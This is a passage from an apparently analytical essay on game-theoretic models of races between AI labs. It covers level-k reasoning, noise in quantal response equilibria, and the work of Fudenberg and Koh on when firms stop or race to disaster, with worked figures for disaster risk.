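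In a cognitive hierarchy, the assumption about level-0 behavior influences choices over more steps of reasoning than in the level-k model. With an average of 1.5 steps, a two-step team chooses 0.74 if step-0 teams are fully safe and 0.41 if they are fully reckless. A level-2 team in the level-k model chooses 0.70 and 0.44 in the same two cases.

Real rivals may start with different assumptions about each other. Suppose one level-1 team expects a safe rival and chooses a safety level of 0.82, while the other expects a reckless rival and chooses 0.33. The second team wins 87% of the time, so the chance of disaster is 60%. That is close to the 67% chance when both teams expect a reckless rival, and far above the 18% chance when both expect a safe one.

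### Ratchets and undercutting

Armstrong and colleagues suggest that teams might reach the equilibrium gradually, with each repeatedly reducing its safety a little in response to the other. Safety falls in the same way in the top row of the table, but there the teams only reason through the steps. If they stop after one or two steps, their safety stays well above the equilibrium level.

This matters most when capabilities are public, because the teams can then undercut each other by tiny amounts. Suppose that one team is 0.3 ahead, that safety changes in steps of 0.01, and that level-0 is fully safe. A level-1 leader stays at full safety and expects to win. A level-1 follower drops to 0.69, just enough to overtake, and wins with a 31% chance of disaster. A level-2 leader expects this and drops to 0.98, which is enough to stay ahead. A level-2 follower still chooses 0.69, so the leader wins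 and the chance of disaster is 2%. In Nash equilibrium, the leader's safety would be 0.3 and the chance of disaster 70%. By another new calculation from the same payoffs, the teams would need about 70 levels of reasoning to reach that equilibrium.

The choice of level-0 can also change whether a policy works. Bova and colleagues study a windfall clause, under which labs promise to give away a share of any extremely large profits from AI. If every lab values the causes that receive the money as highly as its own profits, pledging half the windfall reduces effective enmity from 1 to 0.5. The Nash formula then gives full safety, so the risk of disaster falls from 50% to zero.

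With a reckless level-0, level-1 teams stay at 0.33 and the risk stays at 67%, because a rival that takes no precautions causes a disaster whenever it wins, leaving no windfall to share. For level-2 teams the risk falls only from 56% to 44%. These figures are also new calculations. The clause reduces enmity as intended, but a lab has no reason to respond unless it expects at least some caution from its rivals.

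### What level-0 might be for an AI lab

Crawford and colleagues treat level-0 play mainly as what level-1 players imagine their opponents will do, and report that the estimated share of actual level-0 players is usually zero or small. In a model of a race between labs, level-0 is therefore useful as a description of what each lab would expect a rival to do before thinking about the rival's strategy.

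Level-k models usually assume that level-0 players choose at random. Camerer and colleagues call this assumption a placeholder, and Crawford and colleagues find that experiments on ordinary games generally support it. Labs don't set their safety budgets at random, but a lab that knows nothing about a rival might treat every safety level as equally likely. In the race above, a level-1 lab with this belief chooses a safety level of 0.59, whereas it would choose 0.5 if it were certain that its rival would choose the average, 0.5. Uncertainty about the rival's safety level makes the result of the race harder to influence, so the lab gains less by cutting corners.

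What "random" means also depends on the list of options. If level-0 chooses between full safety and none with equal chances, level 1 chooses 0.75 and the risk falls from 41% to 25%, even though level-0's average safety is one half in both cases. The same issue arises in repeated games. In *Identifying level-k reasoning in repeated games*, Gill and Rosokha (2026) studied a prisoner's dilemma that continues for an unknown number of rounds. They had level-0 choose at random among ten plans for the whole game, such as copying the other player's last move. If level-0 instead chose at random in each round, every higher level would always defect.

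A lab might instead start from rivals' public commitments. In games where players can talk before they act, Crawford and colleagues describe models in which a level-0 player tells the truth and believes what it hears. If two labs promise full safety and each believes the other, both choose a safety level of 0.82. Neither keeps its promise, but the risk of disaster is 18% rather than 50%. The benefit shrinks as the labs begin to suspect each other of reasoning this way, and at level 4 the risk rises to 43%.

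Full speed is a strange choice within this model, though it fits the language of racing. At full enmity, a team with no safety earns nothing whether it wins or loses, so almost any other choice is better. Full speed makes more sense as an assumption about a rival that doesn't believe in the danger. A lab that assumes this will give up much of its own safety, and it may be wrong about the rival.

Current practice has the advantage that outsiders can observe at least some of it. When Nagel's groups repeated the game, she used the average guess from the previous round as the new starting point. The most common depth of reasoning stayed at two steps while the guesses fell. For labs, the equivalent starting point is what rivals did at their last release. If both labs are now at 0.8 and each thinks one step ahead, they choose 0.69 for the next release and 0.61 for the one after. Labs that never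 reason beyond level 1 would still drift towards the Nash equilibrium as each release became the new starting point. Current practice seems the most reasonable starting point while releases are frequent and similar. It is less convincing for a final system worth far more than the earlier ones, because a lab may expect its rivals to behave differently when that system is close.

### Is the choice arbitrary?

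If a modeller can choose any fixed safety level for level-0, level-1 teams can produce any chance of disaster between 18% and 67%, so a modeller who sees the outcome first can always choose a level-0 that fits it. Hargreaves Heap, Rojo Arjona and Sugden (2014), in *How Portable Is Level-0 Behavior*, tested whether this freedom is a problem in practice. They gave people the same labelled options in three games: one that rewarded players for matching, one that rewarded them for not matching, and one in which a hider tried to avoid a seeker. If level-0 responds only to the labels, it should behave the same way in all three games, but predictions based on that assumption failed. They warn that a plausible level-k model that fits the main patterns in such data is weak evidence for the theory, because it may well be possible to find one even if the theory is wrong.

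The failure has more than one possible explanation. Wright and Leyton-Brown (2016), in *Models of Level-0 Behavior for Predicting Human Behavior in Games*, note that the test also assumed the same mix of levels in every game, and people may reason further in some games than in others. Their own answer to the charge of arbitrariness is to fix level-0 in advance, by a rule that applies to any game. They fitted the rule to 142 two-player games from ten studies, testing it each time on games left out of the fitting. It gives extra weight to four kinds of action:

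- the action with the best possible outcome
- the action with the least bad worst outcome
- the action that works best if both players choose it
- any action that can lead to the most equal payoffs

This rule predicted people's choices much better than a random level-0 did in all three models tested, including level-k and cognitive hierarchy.

The rule can also be applied to the Armstrong race, which is another new calculation. A safety level of 0.82 allows the best possible outcome, 0.33 has the least bad worst outcome, and 1 is the best shared choice. Equality doesn't favor any level, because two teams with the same safety always have equal expected payoffs. Wright and Leyton-Brown found that the best possible outcome carries more weight than either the worst outcome or the shared choice, which count about equally, and the rule leaves some weight for random choice. Any mixture with those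 features leads a level-1 team to choose more than 0.5, so a level-0 based on data puts this race on the safer side of Nash equilibrium. The data come from people playing small games for small sums, so this result is better as evidence against assuming the reckless level-0 by default than as a forecast for labs.

A better level-0 model can also change estimates of how many players reason strategically. When Wright and Leyton-Brown assumed that level-0 players choose at random, they estimated that about 37% of the population was level-0. With a more detailed level-0 rule, the estimate rose to 65%. Some choices that had looked strategic were probably nonstrategic choices that the random model could not describe.

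Researchers can also use people's own words to measure what they expect of unsophisticated rivals. In *Revisiting the Intra-Team Communication Method to Elicit Level-k Reasoning in Beauty Contests*, Wang, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) put 72 people into teams of two and let each person send one message to persuade their teammate. Judging by the messages in the two-thirds guessing game, the average guess expected from non-strategic players was 57.6, close to the 55.3 in an earlier experiment with the same design. The players whom Wang and colleagues classified as non-strategic suggested 49.8 on average, which was not statistically significantly different from the expected guess.

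In another game, players' expectations of the non-strategic players didn't match what those players chose. Everyone chose among ten boxes worth between 11 and 20 points, with a bonus for picking the box just to the left of the other team's. Only 39% of the non-strategic players took the 20, which is the choice modellers usually assume for level-0. Records of how the least strategic labs behave may therefore be a poor guide to what their rivals expect of them, and in a level-k model those expectations determine how much safety the rivals give up.

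## When noise removes a safe equilibrium

At a setback risk of 0.6, the reference game has a Nash equilibrium in which both players always choose Safe. Safe is the better choice for any player who puts the chance of a Safe rival above 68%, and in this equilibrium the chance is 100%. But if players sometimes choose Unsafe by mistake, each has slightly less reason to play Safe and so plays it slightly less often, which weakens the other's reason further. If players are precise enough, this process soon stops with both still mostly playing Safe. If they aren't, it continues until both almost always play Unsafe.

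### From three equilibria to one

At 60% risk, the advantage of Safe over Unsafe is D(x) = 32.16x − 21.8, so a symmetric logit equilibrium satisfies

x = 1 / (1 + exp(−λ(32.16x − 21.8)))

The solutions below are new calculations from the payoffs that Fernández Domingos and Han published. At λ = 0.35 there are three, with Safe shares of about 96%, 80% and 0.05%. Substituting 0.96 confirms the first: D(0.96) is 9.07, multiplying by 0.35 gives 3.18, and 1/(1 + exp(−3.18)) is 0.96.

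These are noisy versions of the three Nash equilibria. The 80% solution is a tipping point, like the 68% one in the Nash analysis. If players expect a Safe share slightly above 80%, they respond with an even higher share, and if they expect one slightly below, they respond with an even lower share. Noise has lowered the safe equilibrium from 100% to 96% and raised the tipping point from 68% to 80%.

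As λ falls further, these two equilibria move towards each other. They meet at a Safe share of about 88.5% when λ is about 0.306, and below that value neither exists. Just below it, the only remaining equilibrium has players choosing Safe about 0.13% of the time. This tiny drop in λ cuts a player's expected payoff from 52 to 27. Lowering λ further brings back some Safe play, but only because choices become more random. The Safe share is 1.4% at λ = 0.2 and 38% at λ = 0.05, and it never reaches one half.

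The collapse is slow to show itself when λ is only slightly too low. Suppose λ = 0.30 and both players start out certain that the other will play Safe. Their noisy responses give a Safe share of 96%. If we feed each answer back into the formula, the share is still 88% after ten steps and 78% after twenty, but after twenty-four it is 4%. (These are steps in a calculation, or in a player's reasoning, and not rounds of the race.)

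### The tangency condition

Taking logarithms of the odds turns the equilibrium condition into

ln(x/(1 − x)) = λ(32.16x − 21.8)

The left side is a curve that rises more steeply as x approaches 1. The right side is a straight line that crosses zero at x = 0.678 and has a slope of 32.16λ. When λ is large, the line is steep enough to cross the curve twice on the safe side. As λ falls, the line becomes less steep until it only touches the curve there, and then no longer meets it on that side.

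Where they touch, the line and the curve have the same height and the same slope. The slope of the curve is 1/(x(1 − x)), so the second condition is

32.16λ · x(1 − x) = 1

The left side of this equation is also how many points a player's Safe share changes when the rival's expected Safe share changes by one point. In the safe equilibrium at λ = 0.35, expecting the rival's share to be one point lower reduces a player's own share by 0.43 points, and the reductions shrink toward zero as the players respond to each other. At the critical value, the player's share falls by a full point, so the reductions no longer shrink.

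Using the second condition to eliminate λ from the first gives

x(1 − x) ln(x/(1 − x)) = x − 0.678

which holds at x ≈ 0.8853. The critical value is then λ = 1/(32.16 × 0.8853 × 0.1147) ≈ 0.306.

*Catastrophe by Design in Population Games* (Leonardos, Sakos and colleagues, 2020) proves the general result for a population choosing between two technologies, each with a payoff that rises as more people use it. For any cost difference between the two, there is exactly one critical noise level, with three quantal response equilibria below it, two at it, and one above it. The reference game at 60% risk reduces to this game, and the paper's formula for the meeting point also gives 88.5%.

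They added noise to destroy an equilibrium in which everyone uses a wasteful technology, whereas a safety advocate wants to preserve one in which everyone plays Safe. Noise can also destroy a good equilibrium, because its effect depends on how much a player loses by moving alone, not on which outcome is better for the players together. At 60% risk, a player loses 10.4 points by being the only one to leave mutual Safe and 21.8 by being the only one to leave mutual Unsafe, so noise removes the safe equilibrium first.

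That changes with the level of risk. The next table repeats the tangency calculation for other values of p.

| Setback risk p | Equilibrium that noise can remove | Lowest λ at which it exists | Safe share at that λ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.52 | mostly Safe | 10.6 | 99.7% |
| 0.55 | mostly Safe | 1.02 | 96.6% |
| 0.60 | mostly Safe | 0.306 | 88.5% |
| 0.65 | mostly Safe | 0.141 | 71.6% |
| 0.70 | mostly Unsafe | 0.184 | 17.6% |
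| 0.80 | mostly Unsafe | 0.486 | 5.1% |

Just above the Nash threshold of p = 0.515, the safe equilibrium exists, but noise removes it unless players respond very precisely to payoff differences. At p = 0.52, Safe beats Unsafe by only 0.6 points, even against a rival who is certain to play Safe. Above p = 0.660, noise removes the unsafe equilibrium instead, so it favours safety there.

### Other kinds of noise

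None of this depends on the exact logit formula. *Hysteresis effects of changing parameters of noncooperative games* (2010) notes that modellers assume the noise behind that formula because it makes calculation easier. *Singularities and Catastrophes in Economics* (2019) predicts the same sudden disappearances under any regular QRE. Luce's rule, which raises payoffs to a power, shows the same effect in the reference game. In a new calculation at 60% risk, a mostly safe equilibrium exists only if that power is about 15 or more.

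It matters more whether both players are noisy. Yang, Piliouras and Basanta (2017), in *Bifurcation Mechanism Design*, studied two-action games in which each player has a separate noise level. Suppose one lab in the reference game is a perfect optimiser. It plays Safe every time as long as the other lab does so more than 68% of the time. Facing such a steady rival, the other lab manages 68% at a λ of only 0.072, less than a quarter of the precision that two equally noisy labs need. (This is another new calculation from the published payoffs.)

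### More than two labs

With more labs, there are more rivals who might make a mistake. In a made-up game that isolates this effect, each lab gets 1 from playing Safe if every lab plays Safe and 0 otherwise, and always gets 0.4 from playing Unsafe. Everyone playing Safe is a Nash equilibrium for any number of labs, and it is the best outcome for all of them.

With n labs, the chance that all the others are Safe is xⁿ⁻¹, so the advantage of Safe is xⁿ⁻¹ − 0.4. Solving the logit equation for each n gives the lowest λ at which a mostly safe equilibrium exists. Since λ is hard to interpret, the last column converts it to an error rate, which is how often a lab would choose Unsafe at that λ even if it were certain that every other lab was Safe.

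| Labs | How often each rival must be Safe for Safe to pay | Lowest λ | Highest tolerable error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 40% | any above 0 | just under 50% |
| 3 | 63% | 5.3 | 3.9% |
| 5 | 80% | 7.1 | 1.4% |
| 10 | 90% | 8.8 | 0.5% |

Adding a third lab makes the biggest difference. If everybody chooses at random, a lab with one rival has a 50% chance that the rival is Safe, which is above the 40% it needs to prefer Safe itself. A lab with two rivals has only a 25% chance that both are Safe. At λ = 5, labs play Safe 94% of the time when there are two of them and 13% of the time when there are three.

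After that, the required precision grows slowly. Even with a hundred labs it is only 13.6, although the tolerable error rate has fallen to about 0.03%. The tolerable rate is so low because one unsafe lab ruins the outcome for all the safe ones. If safe labs still gained something when most of the others were safe, they could tolerate more mistakes.

### What the argument needs

Noise removes a safe equilibrium only if a lab must be fairly sure its rivals will act safely for safety to be worthwhile, and the rivals are too erratic for it to be that sure. Quantal response equilibrium also assumes that each lab knows how erratic the others are.

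Noise can remove the safe equilibrium only if a player needs more than 50% confidence that its rival will play Safe before Safe becomes the better choice, at least with two identical players and two actions. If Safe is the better choice against a rival who picks at random, a mostly safe equilibrium exists at every positive λ. In the reference game at 60% risk, a player needs 68% confidence because it does so badly when it alone plays Safe. A setback ruins only the winner, so the only danger a reckless rival poses to a player is that the player might lose the race.

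When a disaster ruins everyone, the required confidence can be much lower. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Racing to Ruin*, model two firms that keep scaling up a technology until they decide to stop for good. As long as either continues, a disaster may end the profits of both. Each firm suspects that the other may be of a type that never stops. If trust is low enough, every equilibrium ends in disaster, which resembles the collapse in the reference game. But in their worked example the threshold is very low. If news of a stop takes two years on average to reach the rival, both firms can stop immediately in equilibrium as long as each puts the chance that the other is rational at about 9% or more. (The 9% follows from their formulas, reading their unit of time as a year.)

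In that example, stopping together is worth ten years of current profit, while racing forever is worth only 1.2 years because a disaster is likely to come soon. A firm that stops while its rival races forever gets 0.7 years, so it has little to lose by taking the chance. The requirement of near-certainty is therefore plausible for labs that mainly fear losing the race, but much less plausible for labs that expect the race to kill them whoever wins.

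At 60% risk, a small error rate is enough to remove the safe equilibrium, because both players know about the errors and respond to them. At the critical λ of 0.306, a player who is certain that their rival will play Safe still plays Unsafe 4% of the time. Experiments are needed to determine how precisely people choose in such games.

### If the stakes are enormous

Labs competing for control of a very valuable technology have more reason to think hard than volunteers playing for £2, who may well be careless. The logit formula supports this objection, since scaling up all payoffs is equivalent to raising λ. Raising only the prize has nearly the same effect. With a prize of 1,000 instead of 100, the critical λ at 60% risk falls from 0.306 to 0.031. If precision per unit of payoff stays constant as the stakes grow, labs should be far above the critical value, and the argument from noise fails.

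Whether the noise stays constant as the stakes rise is an empirical question, and depends partly on what the noise represents. Under Luce's rule it grows with the stakes, because choice probabilities depend only on the ratios of payoffs. It may also grow if it represents private views that the payoff table leaves out, such as how a chief executive feels about a rival winning.

Labs can also get stuck at mutual Unsafe if their choices are noisy while the stakes are still modest. If the stakes then rise, the safe equilibrium exists again, but nothing moves the labs back to it. Mutual Unsafe is still an equilibrium, and greater precision only makes the labs more likely to stay there.

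Leonardos and colleagues rely on this effect, which physicists call hysteresis. They propose a temporary tax on the profits from both technologies, which has the same effect as more noise. In their example, use of the wasteful technology drops abruptly from 69% to 15% as the tax passes the critical level. When the tax ends, the population moves to the efficient technology instead of returning to the wasteful one. In AI labs, the same process could replace safe practices with unsafe ones, and the damage could persist after a brief period of confusion ends.

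### Talks and monitoring

If two labs promise each other that they will play Safe, the promise changes neither their payoffs nor their precision. It can help them choose among existing equilibria, but it can't restore one that noise has removed. At λ = 0.25 and 60% risk, labs that fully believe each other's promises would play Safe 93% of the time. That is a good result, but it lasts only while each lab expects the other to play Safe more often than it actually does.

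If one lab commits to Safe and its rival can verify the commitment, the rival gains 10.4 points by also playing Safe. At λ = 0.30, where two unbound labs have no safe equilibrium, the rival would play Safe 96% of the time. This assumes that one lab is willing to commit first and that its own mistakes can't break the commitment.

Monitoring can also let labs respond to each other. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), two firms choose how fast to develop AI while safety research advances at a steady rate. They can agree to keep pace with safety research, each threatening to race forever if the other breaks away. When the risk from racing is moderate, the threat works only if each firm learns of the other's hidden progress quickly enough, because a long delay lets a cheat build a large lead before its rival reacts. When the risk is low, no monitoring is fast enough,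 and when it is high, the agreement holds however long the delay.

The firms in that model never make mistakes. With noise, a threat to race forever after a single lapse becomes dangerous because an accident can start the race. If two labs each lapse by accident in 1% of their releases, the chance that one of them has set off the race passes one half after 35 releases each. Accidents would take longer to trigger a more forgiving threat, but it would also be a weaker deterrent.

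Better monitoring can make things worse even when firms make no mistakes. In *Racing to Ruin*, faster news makes it safer to stop first, since a rational rival will soon follow. But it also makes it less risky to keep racing until the rival has visibly stopped, and if both firms wait for that, neither stops. When each firm thinks there is about an 8% chance that the other is rational, both can stop at once in equilibrium if news takes more than about 2.3 years to arrive. If the delay is between 0.56 and 2.3 years, every equilibrium is a race to disaster. Stopping becomes likely again only if news arrives even faster. A partial inspection regime could therefore be worse than none, at least when firms have so little confidence in each other's rationality.

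### More ways to play

Besides the two fixed plans, Fernández Domingos and Han study two conditional strategies. A Conditionally Safe player starts with Safe, and a Conditionally Antisocial Safe player starts with Unsafe. Both then copy the rival's last move.

Once these strategies are available, Always Safe is not a Nash equilibrium at any of the three risk levels studied. Against a rival who always plays Safe, the Conditionally Antisocial player plays Unsafe once, gains a half-step lead, and plays Safe from then on. It wins every time and accumulates hardly any risk. At 60% maximum risk, its expected payoff is about 102, compared with 59 for playing Safe throughout (a new calculation from the published rules).

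Conditionally Safe is harder to exploit because it answers an Unsafe first move with an Unsafe move of its own. The two players then alternate, and the one who started Unsafe finishes ahead only if the race has an odd number of rounds. At 60% risk, starting Unsafe still yields 61.6, slightly more than the 59 from cooperating, so Fernández Domingos and Han find no equilibrium at that risk except mutual Unsafe play. Noise removed the simpler game's safe equilibrium at this same risk (p = 0.6), but the larger game has no safe equilibrium there even without noise.

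At 90% risk, Conditionally Safe is the only equilibrium found, and two players who use it play Safe throughout. A Conditionally Safe player who meets an Unsafe one falls half a step behind and stays there, so it loses the race but avoids the setback. Its payoff is 16.6, compared with 6.8 if it also played Unsafe.

By a new calculation from the same payoffs, two Conditionally Safe players are in equilibrium at risks of about 0.652 and above, and two Always Unsafe players at risks up to about 0.756. Both thresholds lie between risk levels used in the experiment. With only the two fixed plans, these thresholds were 0.515 and 0.921. Adding conditional strategies therefore makes safe play harder to sustain at moderate risk and unsafe play harder to sustain at high risk.

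Some of this comes from the scoring, since a lead of half a step wins the entire prize. If a small lead won only slightly more than a tie, one early Unsafe move would gain much less. But to find out whether labs can race safely at a given risk, a modeller has to decide what the labs can see and how they can respond before considering λ.

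## When noise or distrust creates new equilibria

Noise can also give a race a new equilibrium. In one example below, three error-prone labs avoid disaster almost half the time, although three perfect optimisers who all followed the same strategy never would. Distrust can instead make disaster more likely. Two firms may race until disaster if they aren't sure the other is rational, even if they would always stop in time when sure.

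### Why it takes more than two labs

Suppose two identical labs choose between Safe and Unsafe, and Unsafe earns more whatever the rival does. Noise then changes how often they play Safe, but at each λ there is exactly one equilibrium in which both play it equally often. The proof is short. As in the tangency calculation, such an equilibrium satisfies

ln(x/(1 − x)) = λD(x)

where D(x) is the advantage of Safe over Unsafe against a rival who plays Safe with probability x. Since Unsafe is always better, D(x) is negative, and x must be below one half. Now subtract the right side from the left. The difference is hugely negative when x is close to 0 and positive when x is 0.5. Between those points the logarithm curve bends downward, and with a single rival D(x) is a straight line, so the difference bends downward too. A curve like that can cross zero only once on its way to a positive value.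 To return to zero it would have to fall, and then it couldn't rise again before 0.5.

This covers the reference game at any setback risk below 0.515. In that range, there is also no equilibrium in which the two labs play Safe at different rates. If one lab played Safe more often, its rival would face the safer opponent. Safe is more attractive against a safer opponent in that game, so the rival would play Safe more often than the first lab, which is a contradiction.

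In other games different habits are possible. Suppose Safe costs a lab 0.01 when the rival is Unsafe but 1.01 when the rival is Safe, because the lab then gives up an easy win. At λ = 20, both labs can play Safe 10% of the time, as the proof requires. But there is also an equilibrium in which one lab plays Safe 45% of the time and the other almost never does. (The game is made up, and the figures are new calculations.)

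### Three labs, two of which must be safe

With three labs, noise can add equilibria even when all of them behave alike. In this constructed example, the labs avoid a disaster if at least two of them play Safe. Avoiding it adds 1 to every lab's payoff, including that of a lab that played Unsafe, and playing Safe lowers a lab's own payoff by 0.51.

A lab is pivotal when exactly one of the other two is Safe, since its own choice then decides whether the disaster happens. If each rival plays Safe with probability x, the chance of being pivotal is 2x(1 − x), so the advantage of Safe is

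D(x) = 2x(1 − x) − 0.51

A lab's chance of being pivotal peaks at 50%, when x = 0.5. Playing Safe therefore adds at most 0.50 to its expected payoff and subtracts 0.51, so the only symmetric Nash equilibrium has all three labs playing Unsafe. There are also asymmetric equilibria in which two labs always play Safe and the third free-rides. Each of the two is certain to be pivotal and gains 0.49 by playing Safe. But the labs would need some way to settle which of them gets to free-ride.

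With logit noise, there are three symmetric equilibria whenever λ is between about 6.7 and 14.2. At λ = 10 they are as follows.

| Safe share | Chance that a lab is pivotal | Loss from playing Safe | Chance of avoiding disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 47% | 49.8% | 0.012 | 46% |
| 32% | 43.4% | 0.076 | 24% |
| 0.7% | 1.4% | 0.496 | 0.01% |

In the top row, each lab knows that the other two each play Safe with probability near one half, so it is pivotal about half the time. Playing Safe is still a mistake, but it lowers the lab's payoff by only 0.012, and at λ = 10 labs make a mistake that small nearly half the time. These frequent mistakes keep the loss from playing Safe small for the other labs. In the bottom row, hardly any lab plays Safe, so a lab that does gives up 0.51 in payoff for almost no benefit, and labs rarely do it. The middle row is a tipping point between the two.

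In the top row, each lab gets 0.22 on average, compared with zero in the symmetric Nash equilibrium, where all three play Unsafe. The labs would lose this advantage if they chose more precisely. As λ passes 14.2, the mostly random equilibrium disappears, the Safe share falls from 43% to 0.07%, and the chance of avoiding disaster falls from 39% to almost nothing. This is the opposite of what happened in the reference game at 60% risk, where a safe equilibrium disappeared because the players weren't precise enough.

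The example depends on a cost set just above the greatest possible benefit. With a safety cost of 0.55, three symmetric equilibria exist only for λ between about 5.9 and 6.6, and above a cost of about 0.585 there is never more than one. At costs below 0.50, the Nash analysis already has symmetric equilibria in which labs sometimes play Safe, so noise isn't needed to create them. The example therefore proves that noise can create such equilibria, but it is weak evidence about whether noise is likely to do so in a real race.

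With enough labs, noise can create new equilibria even when Unsafe is dominant. Suppose each of ten labs loses 0.001 by playing Safe, plus a further 1 if no other lab is Safe. Unsafe is always better, yet at λ = 10 there are symmetric equilibria with Safe shares of about 49%, 20% and 0.005%. In the 49% equilibrium, a lab's nine rivals choose almost at random, so it is very unlikely to be the only safe one and loses almost nothing by playing Safe.

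### Two firms that can stop for good

Distrust can change a race even if nobody makes mistakes. Asked in January 2026 whether he would support a pause if he knew every competitor would join, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said "I think so." Dario Amodei said he would prefer that too, but that an enforceable agreement was very hard to get. Fudenberg and Koh begin *Racing to Ruin* with this exchange and ask why firms that all want to stop might not stop. The results here follow the August 2026 version, though MIT Economics' *Working Papers* lists a November 2026 revision.

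In the model, each firm advances its technology at a constant speed until it stops for good, since rebuilding its teams and infrastructure would cost too much. A firm's profit rises with its own technology and falls with its rival's. While either firm is still advancing, a disaster can end both firms' profits. Once both have stopped, they keep earning from what they have built. Fudenberg and Koh's *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* instead lets firms pause and resume, and finds that racing and keeping pace with safety are both equilibria at intermediate risk.

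Suppose first that each firm sees immediately when the other stops, and that their rationality is common knowledge. A firm that races a moment longer raises all its future profits by a small percentage but takes a small chance of losing them all. It should continue as long as the percentage gain per year is greater than the hazard, the yearly rate at which disasters arrive. The gain is easiest to calculate for a firm that assumes its rival has stopped at the same level of technology, which is the most optimistic belief a racing firm could hold. Fudenberg and Koh prove that no equilibrium has firms racing past the point where the hazard begins to exceed even this gain.

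At that ceiling, a firm would stop if its rival already had. So if both are still racing when they reach it, either can stop, certain that the other will follow immediately. A firm that kept racing would earn at most what it could against a rival that had stopped, which is less than it earns by stopping. The argument also applies to more than two firms. The firms never stop before a monopolist would, which sets a lower limit.

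The ceiling doesn't make the race safe. In one of the paper's examples, two firms compete for shares of a growing market, and the hazard starts at 0.2 a year and grows 40% a year. If the market is always split equally, both firms stop after 1.0 years. If shares depend moderately on who is ahead, the race lasts between 1.9 and 3.5 years. A new calculation from the same formulas gives a 22% chance of disaster in the first case and between 44% and 78% in the second. The equilibrium that Fudenberg and Koh plot for the second case is at the ceiling.

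### When news of a stop arrives late

Outsiders might not immediately know that a lab has stopped training larger models. In the second version of the model, news of a stop reaches the rival after a random delay. The firm that stops first loses ground in the meantime and is still exposed to disaster. If the delay is long enough, neither firm wants to stop first, and racing forever becomes an equilibrium even for two firms that are known to be rational.

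Fudenberg and Koh work this out for a race in which the danger stays constant. If we read their unit of time as a year, a firm's own progress raises its profit at a rate of 50% a year, and its rival's progress lowers it at 25%. Firms discount future profits at 10%, and the hazard is 1, so a disaster arrives after a year on average. (These numbers break one of the model's stated conditions, that the discount rate be higher than the difference between the two growth rates. The payoffs stay finite anyway, because disaster cuts the race short.)

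Measured in years of current profit, stopping together is then worth 1/0.1 = 10, racing forever is worth 1/(0.1 + 1 − 0.5 + 0.25) ≈ 1.18, and stopping while the rival races forever is worth 1/(0.1 + 1 + 0.25) ≈ 0.74.

If news arrives at a rate of ω per year, the average delay is 1/ω years. A firm that stops first, against a rival that will follow when it hears, gets

0.74 + 9.26 × ω/(ω + 1.35)

When ω is 1/15, this equals the 1.18 from racing forever. Racing forever is therefore an equilibrium between firms known to be rational only if news takes at least 15 years on average to arrive. With a hazard of 0.6 instead of 1, the minimum is seven years, by a new calculation from the paper's formula. Slow news alone seems a poor explanation for a race to disaster, at least at this level of danger.

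Shorter delays cause a milder problem, because each firm would like the other to stop first. With an average delay of one month, a firm gets about 9.6 if its rival stops first and it follows on hearing the news, but 9.1 if it stops first. This is a war of attrition, in which both sides lose by holding out but each hopes the other will give in. When both firms could stop together, racing on destroys value at a rate of 7.5 years of profit per year, so the loss from a single month is slightly more than a firm can hope to gain by outlasting its rival. Fudenberg and Koh prove that once news is fast enough, the expected overshoot past the ceiling is at most of the same order as the delay.

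### A rival that may never stop

Suppose that each firm might be of a type that never stops. A firm knows its own type but not its rival's, and its trust in the rival is the probability it assigns to the rival being rational rather than of this type. A rational rival cares only about its own profit, but it will stop as soon as it hears that the other firm has, because at this level of danger continuing alone is unprofitable.

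The table gives the payoffs when news takes two years on average. They are new calculations from the published formulas.

| What the firm does | If the rival is rational | If the rival never stops |
|---|---|---|
| Stops now, as a rational rival also does | 10 | 0.74 |
| Races until it hears that the rival has stopped | 5.45 | 1.18 |
| Stops first, and a rational rival follows on hearing | 3.24 | 0.74 |
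| Races forever, as a rational rival also does | 1.18 | 1.18 |

Suppose rational firms are expected to stop together today. Compared with waiting for news, a firm that stops gains 10 − 5.45 = 4.55 if its rival is rational and loses 1.18 − 0.74 = 0.44 if it isn't. Stopping is worthwhile when the odds that the rival is rational are at least 0.44/4.55, which gives the threshold of about 9% trust, or 8.7% more exactly.

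Stopping is riskier for a firm if nobody expects a joint stop. The firm gains only 3.24 − 1.18 = 2.07 over racing when its rival is rational, and still loses 0.44 when the rival isn't. For stopping to be worthwhile, the odds that the rival is rational must now be at least 0.21, which corresponds to trust of about 17.4%.

When trust is below 8.7%, every equilibrium is a race to disaster. A rational rival might already have stopped without the firm knowing, or it might still be racing and ready to follow if the firm stops. Fudenberg and Koh show that in either case, stopping is worth at most 4.55 more than waiting for news. At such low trust, that gain is too unlikely to outweigh the likely loss of 0.44, so waiting is always better. Both firms reason this way, so neither stops and no news ever comes.

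Between 8.7% and 17.4%, rational firms all stop at once in some equilibria and race forever in others, because each will stop if it expects a rational rival to do the same, but neither will go first. Distrust creates the racing equilibria. With the same two-year delay and no doubt about rationality, firms would stop in every equilibrium.

When trust is above 17.4%, stopping first is worthwhile as long as a rational rival is still likely to be racing and listening for news. Two rational firms may still race forever, but the probability of this is limited. If a rational firm's probability of holding out forever is above 0.21 divided by the odds of rationality, its rival always does better by stopping than by holding out too, so the rival eventually stops. Both firms can therefore hold out only if neither one's probability is above that figure, and the chance that both do is at most the figure's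 square. This limit is 24% when trust is 30%, and 4.4% when trust is 50%.

These limits apply only when both firms are in fact rational. In this example, one firm that never stops makes disaster certain. If trust is accurately estimated at 10%, both firms are rational in only 1% of cases, and an equilibrium in which rational firms stop at once prevents disaster only in those cases. Coordination does much more good if both firms are rational but have underestimated each other.

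The thresholds are also sensitive to the hazard. With the delay still at two years, a new calculation from the same formulas gives the lowest trust at which any equilibrium involves stopping. This minimum rises from 1.6% at a hazard of 2 to 8.7% at a hazard of 1 and 38% at a hazard of 0.6, because in a less dangerous race a firm loses more by stopping alone and less by waiting for news. If the hazard is below 0.5, no amount of trust helps, because a firm would keep racing even after its rival had stopped.

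### Why faster news can hurt before it helps

Faster news makes both waiting and stopping first more attractive. When the delay falls from two years to one, waiting lowers a firm's payoff by 3.1 instead of 4.55 if its rival is rational and has stopped, and still raises it by 0.44 if the rival never stops. The firm therefore needs more trust to join a simultaneous stop. It needs less trust to stop first, because the payoff from doing so rises from 3.24 to 4.68.

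The next table repeats the calculation for other delays, again with a hazard of 1. The percentages are levels of trust.

| Average delay | Every equilibrium races forever | Stopping at once and racing forever are both equilibria | Every equilibrium has some chance of stopping |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 years | below 6.9% | 6.9% to 30% | above 30% |
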